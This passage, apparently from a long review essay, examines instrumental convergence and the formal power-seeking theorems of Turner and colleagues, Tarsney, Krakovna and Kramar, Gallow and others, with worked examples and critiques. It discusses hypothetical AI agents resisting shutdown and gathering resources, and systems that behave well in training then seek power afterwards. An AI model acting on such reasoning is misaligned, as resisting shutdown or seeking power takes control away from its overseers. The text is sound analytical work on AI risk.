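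Some people take this to mean that developers should build world models explicitly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general agents need world models, then trains a language model to simulate agents' environments. That may well be useful, but the theorem gives only weak support for it, since a sufficiently general agent would contain a world model even if it were trained without an explicit one. The term "world model" adds to the confusion, because people use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict the effects of actions (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

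Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it has a model as a working part. Richens and Everitt discuss a study by Li and co-authors of a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity represented the state of the board, and when the experimenters altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is direct evidence, which the theorems cannot provide, that the language model uses a representation of the board, but it concerns the present position and not what each move would lead to. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular. Requiring the system to respond sensibly to every such alteration means requiring it to adapt well to interventions, and by the 2024 theorem that already amounts to assuming that it has a causal model.

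## Power and the theorem that most goals favour it

Richens and his co-authors could recover an agent's model of the world only because they knew its goal. An older and more influential argument holds that nearly any goal gives an AI system reason to stay switched on and gather resources, so it is meant to apply even when the goal is unknown.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His standard example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play when it is off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also want more computing power and, as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds, money for chess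 books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get these things.

Omohundro first used a coherence argument to show that a self-improving system would remove any circular preferences and end up maximising expected utility. He then asked what such a system would do. Shah's later objection applies to the first step, since a utility maximiser in this sense might do anything. The second step still works if the utility depends on an outcome in the world, such as winning at chess, that the system can better achieve by lasting longer.

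In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the claim the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He added that software that can copy itself may not value the survival of any one copy, and that an agent facing equally strong rivals may find further resources not worth acquiring. But even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck that it had made them, as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

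Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. For example, Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it.

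### The 2019 exchange

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in an article that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the Facebook discussion that followed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied with a small decision problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot's optimal policy is to press the button, that this requires no hatred or survival instinct, and that it was "a simple mathematical observation".

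Zador questioned whether this was optimal. He argued that killing people is risky because others will retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field around its off switch. Both men could be right, depending on what else pressing the button does. Suppose, for illustration, that the human switches the robot off 1% of the time. If pressing the button has no other effects, it raises the chance of coffee from 0.99 to 1. If it also leads other people to stop the robot 2% of the time, the chance is only 0.98, and the robot should leave the human alone. Russell was right about the problem he had described, but Zador was describing a different one. Russell added that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off.

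LeCun argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to survive once it has delivered it. He said designers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of the objective, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more. He also argued that even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable, and that a machine built only to stop a dangerous AI would beat it, given similar computing power. Bostrom's paperclip example casts doubt on the first point, since a robot might keep checking that the coffee had arrived, and would have to survive to do so. Most of the later argument was about the safeguards. Russell observed that Facebook had itself given a very powerful system the wrong objective, by maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective.

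Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people could handle imperfectly specified values, and how sure of that they needed to be. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, argued in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants should instead have fixed an environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective, and then debated the probability that seeking power is optimal. He and four co-authors, including Rohin Shah, had worked out a way to do this.

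### The definition of POWER

A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action the agent takes. A reward function R assigns every state a number, which the agent receives each time it is in that state. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value of a state s, written V*_R(s, γ), is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from s.

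Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which the NeurIPS conference published in 2021, keep the states, actions and probabilities fixed and let the reward function vary. They start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a probability distribution D over reward functions, they define

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

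POWER is a state's average optimal value, with the reward for the present state removed and the result rescaled. The definition removes the present reward because the agent is already in that state and can't change it. It rescales because totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that collected the same reward r at every future step would have a total of γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this back into r. POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per step. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the same reasons for both adjustments.

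An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER as the state the other leads to. The comparison is between two actions across a range of possible goals, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns one variable and one utility.

### An example with four final states

Suppose a robot can either accept shutdown or walk into a hallway with doors to three rooms, A, B and C. Shutdown and the three rooms are final states, which the robot can never leave. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

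After shutdown the robot collects the same reward forever, and the average of one such number is 1/2, so shutdown has POWER 1/2. From the hallway, the robot can choose the best of three rooms. The chance that all three rewards are below x is x³, so the best of them averages

∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 3/4,

which is the hallway's POWER. Walking into the hallway therefore seeks more POWER than accepting shutdown. The robot does lose something by it. At the start it could still reach all four final states, which in the limit of no discounting gives the starting state a POWER of 4/5. The hallway counts as power-seeking only because the alternative is worse.

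The robot's behaviour depends on its actual reward function, so POWER alone does not determine it. As γ approaches 1, time spent in the hallway stops mattering and the robot heads for the best of the four final states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is optimal for a quarter of reward functions. At lower γ, shutdown is optimal more often, because the robot has to spend a step in the hallway before reaching a room. If the hallway's reward is random in the same way, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4. That is 0.275 at γ = 0.9, and one half at γ = 0, when only the next state's reward counts.

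The figure of one quarter does not depend on the rewards being uniformly distributed. If we square every reward, so that high ones become rarer, shutdown is still best a quarter of the time, because squaring does not change which reward is highest. Squaring does change POWER, to 1/3 for shutdown and 3/5 for the hallway.

### How the proof uses symmetry

A reward function that assigns 0.9 to shutdown and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 to rooms A, B and C favours shutdown. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and room A makes room A the best place to be. The same swap turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours a room. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, since a second swap restores the original. So at least as many reward functions favour a room as favour shutdown.

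Swapping shutdown's reward with room B's or room C's produces still more reward functions that favour the rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18.

To generalise this, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these visits multiplied by the rewards. If we relabel the states and move the rewards along with the labels, the value stays the same. Now suppose that relabelling turns everything the agent could do after one action into part of what it could do after another. Then any reward function that favours the first action has a relabelled counterpart that favours the second, and the counting works as before. (The theorem also requires that the agent cannot get the same options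 by some other route.)

With discounting, such a match is hard to find because the whole route has to correspond. If an agent instead maximises its long-run average reward, only where it ends up matters, so Turner and colleagues need to compare only the final states and repeating cycles it can reach. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, replacing its scoring with arbitrary reward functions. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one "game over" screen forever. By staying alive, the player can reach thousands of other final outcomes, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately.

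The same result holds for any single state in which an agent could stay. In the example, room A is also best for only a quarter of reward functions. A robot that maximises average reward will tend not to stay forever in a particular room, but it may well pass through. It cannot leave shutdown, however, so it has to avoid entering that state at all unless staying there is best.

### What "most" and "tend to" mean

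Turner and colleagues define both expressions exactly. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal, compared with another, if in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the other. They define the orbit of a probability distribution over reward functions in the same way, and "tends to seek POWER" also refers to this kind of majority.

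"Most" can therefore mean exactly half. Under a further condition, which the robot's example meets, the majority is strict in at least some orbits. The ratio of three to one comes from counting the arrangements, not from the theorem. Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with a million such symmetries must create a stronger tendency than one with a single symmetry.

The definition counts every arrangement of rewards in an orbit equally, however likely anyone is to build a system with those rewards. The 2019 dispute, however, was largely about which objectives people would choose. LeCun argued that competent people would not choose one that makes a machine resist shutdown, though he never denied that many such objectives exist. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that do not reward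 harmful power-seeking. POWER also depends on which reward functions are considered. If D contains only the one that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER possible.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If there were five distinguishable ways of being shut down, and the robot could choose among them after accepting shutdown, shutdown would be best for five-eighths of reward functions and would give more POWER than the hallway (5/6 against 3/4). One answer is that a robot that stays on can usually be switched off later. If all five ways remain open from the hallway, then in the limit of no discounting, entering it is at least as good as accepting shutdown for every reward function. But the modeller still has to judge whether they do remain open in the system in question.

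This framework assigns rewards to states. It therefore excludes the utility function Shah constructed, which awards a point for taking a particular action, unless the states record the agent's actions. The theorem thus avoids his objection by restricting what can be a goal, as maximum entropy goal-directedness did.

Defining power as the ability to achieve many goals does not guarantee that most goals favour it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in a small environment. From the starting state, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which the agent can reach three final states. Going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. Yet with uniformly distributed rewards, going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because one of those two final states is usually the best and going north first would be a detour. This can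 happen because POWER averages how well the agent can do across goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many, whereas what most goals favour depends only on how many goals gain.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems cover optimal policies in processes with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. They caution that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

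### Empowerment and the power to attain goals

Before POWER, researchers often measured an agent's control over its surroundings by its "empowerment". This is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and what it observes n steps later, or roughly how much its choices can change what it sees. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. The robot in the hallway has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which falls to zero after shutdown.

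Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires a choice of n, which can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows. They also object that empowerment is calculated for one moment at a time. They compare two environments where an agent passes through one of several states now and reaches one of several others later. In the first, the earlier choice restricts the later one, while in the second the two are independent. Empowerment is the same in both, but POWER tends to be higher in the second, where the agent can get the best reward at both moments. They grant that adjusting empowerment could handle such cases.

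POWER has a related difficulty with agents that do not know their options. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by the definition anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. An appendix therefore defines a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward function instead of the optimal one. In its example, an agent at first acts at random, then learns how to reach three final states, and finally learns how to reach all five. With uniform rewards, its POWER under this version would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6 while it stayed in the same state.

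Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also judge power by what people can actually do, but for the opposite purpose. They want an AI system to increase the power of the humans around it. A goal, for them, is a set of states that a person might want to reach. C_g is the probability that the person reaches goal g, discounted for delay and based on a model of how people really behave. The person's power is

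I = log₂ Σ_g (C_g)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so on this measure a person in the hallway would also have 1.58 bits if each room were a separate goal and we ignored the delay.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula's shape from axioms, one of which is that reliable control counts for more than unreliable control. For example, one person might choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses, one deciding between outcomes A and B and the other between C and D. With ζ = 2, the value they recommend, and no discounting, the choice between certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The choice between coin tosses gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because the person can reach each of the four outcomes with probability only ½. With ζ = 1 the two would be equal. POWER is also higher for the certain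 outcomes, at 0.67 to 0.62 with uniform rewards, though the gap looks smaller.

### Tarsney's decision trees

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replaces the Markov decision process with a finite decision tree, which contains the agent's choices and chance events, and in which every path ends in an outcome. The agent's goals are a utility function over those outcomes, so there are no rewards to discount or add up over time. Each strategy produces a lottery, which gives a probability for each outcome, and having power means having many lotteries to choose from.

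Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with "random" agents, which maximise expected utility and get their utility functions from a probability distribution. Under this distribution, shuffling a utility function's values among outcomes must not change how likely that function is, every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if, for every such distribution, a random agent offered two situations is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation than not, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

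Tarsney then defines four ways in which situation X can give an agent more power than situation Y:

| Relation | Condition | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside the set that X offers, away from its edge | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | weak |
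| Permuted interiority | as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | strict |

Survival fits inclusion if a living agent can, by doing nothing, get whatever would have happened after its death. Money or computing power might fit interiority, since they can make an agent slightly better at pursuing anything. These two results are close to trivial, and Tarsney quotes a warning from J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, that one can define power so that it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that the results still imply something about behaviour, because if X beats Y by interiority, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will run some small risk of a bad outcome to get X.

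Relabelling is the same device as the swap in Turner's proof. A robot in the hallway can no longer reach shutdown, so the hallway includes what shutdown offers only after we exchange the labels of shutdown and room A. Permuted interiority does not apply, because an outcome that is sure to happen always lies at the edge of a set of lotteries. Tarsney's general result therefore guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the hallway as shutdown, although here the agent is more likely to choose the hallway.

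The general result is weak because the extra options may appeal only to agents that would have made the same choice without them. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the up option into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), so going down offers a equivalent of going up plus one extra option. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will still go up, and an agent with the opposite preference would go down even without the extra option. The two directions are therefore equally likely.

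Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations can be even weakly convergent if its strict preferences must be strictly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one, with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, expects 1 from the first situation and 5/6 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which situation a random agent is more likely to prefer depends on which kind of agent is more common, and the three conditions do not determine that.

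POWER ranks every pair of states, but only after someone has chosen a reward distribution. If these outcomes are final states with uniform rewards, both situations have a POWER of exactly 0.6. If we square each reward, which makes high rewards rarer, being able to make one outcome likelier gives slightly more POWER than being able to rule one out (0.44 against 0.42).

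## Whether the power theorems apply to trained systems

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern optimal policies, and "most goals" in them means most ways of shuffling a set of rewards among the states. Engineers instead choose a reward function and adjust a neural network until it scores well enough, long before it is optimal. Critics on the forums doubted that the theorems applied to the resulting systems, and Turner came to agree with some of them.

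### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

After the first version of the paper appeared in 2019, Richard Ngo told Turner on the forums that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that the optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive fitness, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and that a person who had it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. This does not help predict what people do. He also said that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and take infinite computing power to find. He compared such policies to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only when the task is very simple.

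He also thought Turner had the wrong picture of how a system gets its goals. If a system can already make long-term plans and someone then trains it on a random reward function, it will probably learn to protect itself and gather resources. But a network that starts with random weights and trains on a random reward function will probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. People also control the rewards throughout training, so they might produce intelligent systems that never learn to be ambitious on a large scale.

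Turner defended studying optimal policies as a simplified first step, like the physicist's assumption that a cow is a sphere. A theory of nearly optimal agents would be more useful but harder to develop, and he thought that starting with optimal agents would make it easier. He also argued that we can rule out some behaviour without knowing the best policy. Someone who cannot predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game can still be confident that he will not allow checkmate in two moves. Likewise, if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a more intelligent system should see it too. Ngo replied that some simplified models worsen people's understanding of a subject, and that Turner had not shown that his was useful.

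The chess argument answers the complaint about optimality well, since Kasparov does not play optimally either. But it assumes the system has a goal that shutdown would frustrate, and Ngo doubted that training would reliably produce such a goal.

Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still found the theorems interesting, but as results about utility functions that a system might use in its own planning, not about optimal policies for a reward function. His view had started to change by September 2021, when he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want in a very powerful AI system. By 2022 he was also arguing that training does not generally produce a system that aims at reward. In a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable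 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, published that year, he and Prasad Tadepalli repeat the point that reward changes the network during training but does not ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations.

### A log of the agent's actions

While Turner was revising the paper, a commenter called Ofer raised a different problem. The result depends on how the modeller describes the states. In the earlier example, a robot can accept shutdown or walk into a hallway with three rooms. Suppose that after this choice it always presses one of three buttons, and a log records which one. In the hallway, each button leads to a different room. After shutdown the buttons do nothing, but the log still records the press, so there are now three final states on each side. If their rewards are independent and random, shutdown leads to the best final state for half of reward functions, up from a quarter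 without the log. POWER, the average value of a state over many reward functions, is now the same on both sides.

In general, if the number of actions never changes and the state includes a full log, the possible futures form a tree in which every branch has the same shape. With independent random rewards, every state then has equal POWER. Ofer believed that the argument for instrumental convergence should survive the addition of a log that affects nothing else in the world, and concluded that something was wrong with using independent random rewards to measure instrumental convergence. He added that the environment does not need an actual log, because if the world is deterministic and its past can be worked out from its present, its state normally records everything the agent has done.

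Turner accepted the mathematics but replied that a reward function that can depend on the log is like one of Shah's utility functions over histories. Such a function can favour any sequence of actions, so there is no particular behaviour that most of these functions favour. The goals that people give to machines have more structure. A reward function from the original environment does not depend on the log, so adding the log leaves its optimal policy unchanged, and most reward functions of this kind still favour avoiding shutdown.

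Turner also thought the log was unrealistic because it keeps recording a robot's choices after the robot has been blown up. A security camera would not do this, since a destroyed robot can no longer affect what the camera films. Ofer replied that one could instead imagine the robot shut in a box, where it still makes choices but cannot influence anything outside.

By the end, Ofer and Turner agreed about what the theorems implied but disagreed about which goals to count. Ofer wanted to give simpler reward functions more weight, since few simple ones depend on a log. Turner pointed out that one can calculate POWER with any weighting, but he was not sure that Ofer's would have the expected effect, because there are also simple ways to reward a series of actions. Someone has to choose the weighting before applying the theorem, so the theorem cannot settle this disagreement.

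Ofer also noticed that the theorem's conditions are hard to meet once chance is involved. In Pac-Man, being caught always leads to the "game over" screen. If a ghost moves at random, a player who escapes may be unable to guarantee reaching any particular final state. No relabelling can then turn the option of being caught into one of the options left after escaping, so the proof fails.

The conclusion can fail too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game has four final states, which are being caught, A, B and C. A player who escapes can aim for A, B or C, and reaches the chosen state with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. Suppose also that one final state has a reward of 0 and the rest have 1. If the 0 belongs to A, B or C, being caught earns 1, while escaping earns at most 0.95 because the player risks reaching the state with no reward. So three of the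 four possible arrangements favour being caught. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, three of the four arrangements favour escaping.

### Random reward functions and learned goals

Ngo's other main objection was that power-seeking happens after training, in pursuit of goals the system has learned, and that the goals a network might learn are very different from the set of all reward functions. It might be easy to train neural networks to follow rules but very hard to train them to plan for outcomes. They could then do well on almost any reward function without ever seeking power. Turner agreed that this was important and that the theorems left it out.

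Another forum commenter made the related point that shuffling the rewards and retraining produces a different agent. The theorems therefore show that an agent picked from all those trained on the shuffled rewards would probably seek power, which is weaker than showing that any particular agent probably will.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A when its parameter is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B, n times over, if there are n ways of shuffling θ that turn any preference for A into a preference for B. The shuffled parameters must be ones the modeller allows, and different shuffles must never lead to the same parameter.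 (Flint used the same word for a physical property of a system, whereas here it describes how a procedure responds to its settings.)

For a procedure like this, every orbit, meaning every set of parameters that are shuffled versions of one another, satisfies

number of θ with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ) ≥ n × number of θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ).

The proof works by counting. Suppose Pac-Man can be caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. A player who maximises utility will choose to be caught. Swapping the utilities of being caught and eating the cherry makes the player choose the cherry, and swapping those of being caught and eating the apple makes the player choose the apple. The same two swaps work if the utilities start as 10, 0 and 5. Two of the six possible arrangements therefore favour being caught, and the swaps turn them into the other four, which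 favour survival. This also answers a question the 2021 paper left open by showing that more symmetries of this kind guarantee a larger majority.

Nothing in the argument requires the player to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli show that it covers many procedures, and Turner has listed others elsewhere. They include:

- maximising expected utility, or minimising it;
- choosing better outcomes more often than worse ones, but not always;
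- sampling a few plans at random and taking the best;
- accepting any plan that is good enough;
- trying out actions for a while, estimating the reward of each, and then taking the one that seems best;
- choosing a final outcome uniformly at random.

A procedure that always chooses to be caught, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable. The random procedure is on the list even though it ignores its parameter. It survives two times out of three only because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. It "tends to seek power" in the paper's sense without having any goal, so the phrase means less here than it did for Omohundro or Bostrom.

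The result also depends on whether the parameter assigns rewards to actions or to final outcomes, as Turner and Tadepalli show with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If the parameter assigns a reward to each action, four-fifths of the arrangements of five different rewards favour something other than the ladder. Now suppose that every other action is fatal. If the parameter instead assigns rewards to final outcomes, most arrangements favour the ladder, because it keeps more of those outcomes available. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful for getting a system to achieve something.

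They then ask which learning algorithms are retargetable over outcomes. The reward in their example depends on the items that the player is carrying at the end. An early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room. Since it stays there whatever the items are worth, no change of reward can retarget it. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, but for some reason settles for the key in the first room. The key must then be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values will make the algorithm go and get the sword. (A perfect player would leave in either case, to collect both.)

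Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people value methods that can teach many different tasks. On this view, the agents of 2022 were safe because they could not learn the long series of actions needed to stop people from switching them off. This is consistent with part of Ngo's point, that a poor learner trained on a random reward will not become ambitious, but it implies that this protection weakens as training improves.

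Applying the theorem to a real system still requires assuming that swapping two rewards and training again would reverse the system's behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli expect different rewards to produce different internal goals, but they call this speculation. The assumption could fail if some behaviours are much easier to learn than others. For example, a network that readily learns to stand still might keep doing so even when it is retrained with the reward in a distant room. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results are no cause for concern if a system's goals match human interests.

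### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar try to account for what training rules out. They assume that an agent learns a goal, meaning a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours. They take this definition from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote. For simplicity, they treat the goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was the best available in every state it visited during training.

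CoinRun, the game in which the coin was always at the far right during training, shows why this set can contain more than one goal. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level both explain everything the agent did in training. The two goals lead to different behavior only when somebody moves the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent enters a new state from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down. The others lead to other unfamiliar states, including n states that it can keep revisiting. Shuffling the rewards of unfamiliar states does not change which actions were best during training, so every shuffled version of a compatible goal is also compatible.

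The shutdown state pays its reward once, while a state that the agent keeps revisiting pays again and again. Let V be the number of visits, with later ones discounted, and suppose the agent cares enough about the future for V to be greater than 1. If shutdown is the best choice, then

r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(other state) > r(other state).

When the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the larger one V times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down, so it stays on. There are n such swaps, each giving the larger reward to a different state, so the retargetability theorem applies. Ignoring ties, the agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set.

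If the robot's hallway is new to it and it can stay in any of the three rooms, this fraction is three-quarters. But the true figure can be much higher because shutdown is assumed to give its reward only once. At γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the reward for a single visit. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best room, which is true of one reward function in 4,000.

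The theorem also requires that no reward be negative. If every state's reward were instead between −1 and 0, staying on would mean receiving a negative reward ten times, and shutdown would be best for about 86% of reward functions. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem because their agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever, so adding the same amount to every state's reward, or subtracting it, doesn't change which option is best.

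The assumptions Krakovna and Kramar would like to see relaxed include that no reward is negative and that training picks a goal at random from those compatible with training. The second fits their own example badly. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of new levels just as it had in old ones, as if it were applying the same simple rule, whereas a goal picked at random would assign arbitrary rewards in places the agent had never seen. If learned goals carry over from familiar situations to similar new ones, an agent's attitude to shutdown will depend on which familiar situations the new one resembles. *The Veto Variable* similarly judges that their paper replaces the idealisation of optimality with one about compatibility with training.

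*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a reason to think that training might produce power-seeking systems more often than choosing reward functions at random would. A system that has its own goal and expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour will behave well during training and receive high reward. Training may then reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. Once the system notices that training is over, it could seek power more openly. This argument assumes that the system already has far-reaching goals and understands its own training, but it does not depend on counting reward functions.

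### Gallow on random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as random, and asks what would follow. Gallow calls the agent Sia and assumes she is rational, so she chooses the act with the highest expected utility. We have no reason in advance to expect her to prefer one possible world to another, and learning how much she wants some worlds tells us nothing about how much she wants others.

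In a single decision, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever the acts are. But with three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose one act leads to a known outcome, a second to one of two equally likely outcomes, and a third to one of four equally likely outcomes, with all seven outcomes different. The agent's expected utility for an act is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages of more outcomes vary less. If the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, the standard deviations for the three acts are in the ratio 1 to 0.71 to 0.5. The certain act is therefore the most likely to be the best and also the most likely to be the worst. Its probability of being the best is 38%, compared with 33% for the act with two possible outcomes and 29% for the act with four.

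Gallow therefore finds a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In a choice between three acts, even the least favoured has at least a 25% chance of being chosen. The bias does not obviously favour survival, because if Sia is a new and disruptive presence, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. The Pac-Man example above, in which some goals mostly favour being caught, shows how this could happen.

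When decisions come in a series, Gallow finds two more biases. One is towards acts that leave more choices for later, which agrees with Turner's result about the hallway. The other is towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom had argued. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author disagree, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, resources or power. In a particular decision, having more choices later can coincide with these things or conflict with them. Thorstad reports Gallow's example that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

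Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion about survival because he assumes that an agent that lives and does nothing gets the same outcomes as one that dies. Gallow's possible worlds are detailed enough to include what Sia chose, so a world where she is alive and idle differs from one where she is dead, and she might prefer either. Gallow thinks real agents face choices between outcomes this detailed. Ofer's point about the log is similar, since in both cases describing the outcomes more fully weakens the result.

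### Thorstad's three criticisms

Thorstad thinks an argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the usual version of instrumental convergence, namely that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but very few want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. He makes three criticisms of the attempt to derive this stronger claim from the theorems.

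He first points out that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. If a system were trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop, but that resistance does not show that it would try. A system whose goal was to save the whales could also seek POWER in Turner's sense, and so put itself in a better position to save them.

Thorstad then describes "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available elsewhere, so by Turner's theorem going in is best for most reward functions. With 97 such states and a hallway of three rooms, it would be best for 97% of them in the limit of no discounting. Taken at face value, the theorem implies that we could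 make a dangerous system harmless by telling it about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but this reply relies on assumptions about what agents value instead of on counting states. Thorstad has some sympathy with it, but points out that the original argument against shutdown depended on the same sort of counting.

Thorstad's last criticism is that the shuffled goals have no influence on what an agent does. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on these two acts describes a person who would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more arrangements that favour crime. None of this makes him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random. He thinks a superintelligent system could learn that shutting down is better than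 disempowering humanity even if its training were far from perfect.

The comparison is a good objection to treating the fraction of shuffled goals as a probability, but it does not show that training will succeed. Thorstad relies on a reasonably good learner and reasonably good training data, and people who worry about alignment dispute whether those are enough. The theorems cannot settle this dispute because, as he says, the 2021 model leaves out learning.

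### Tarsney on near-absolute power

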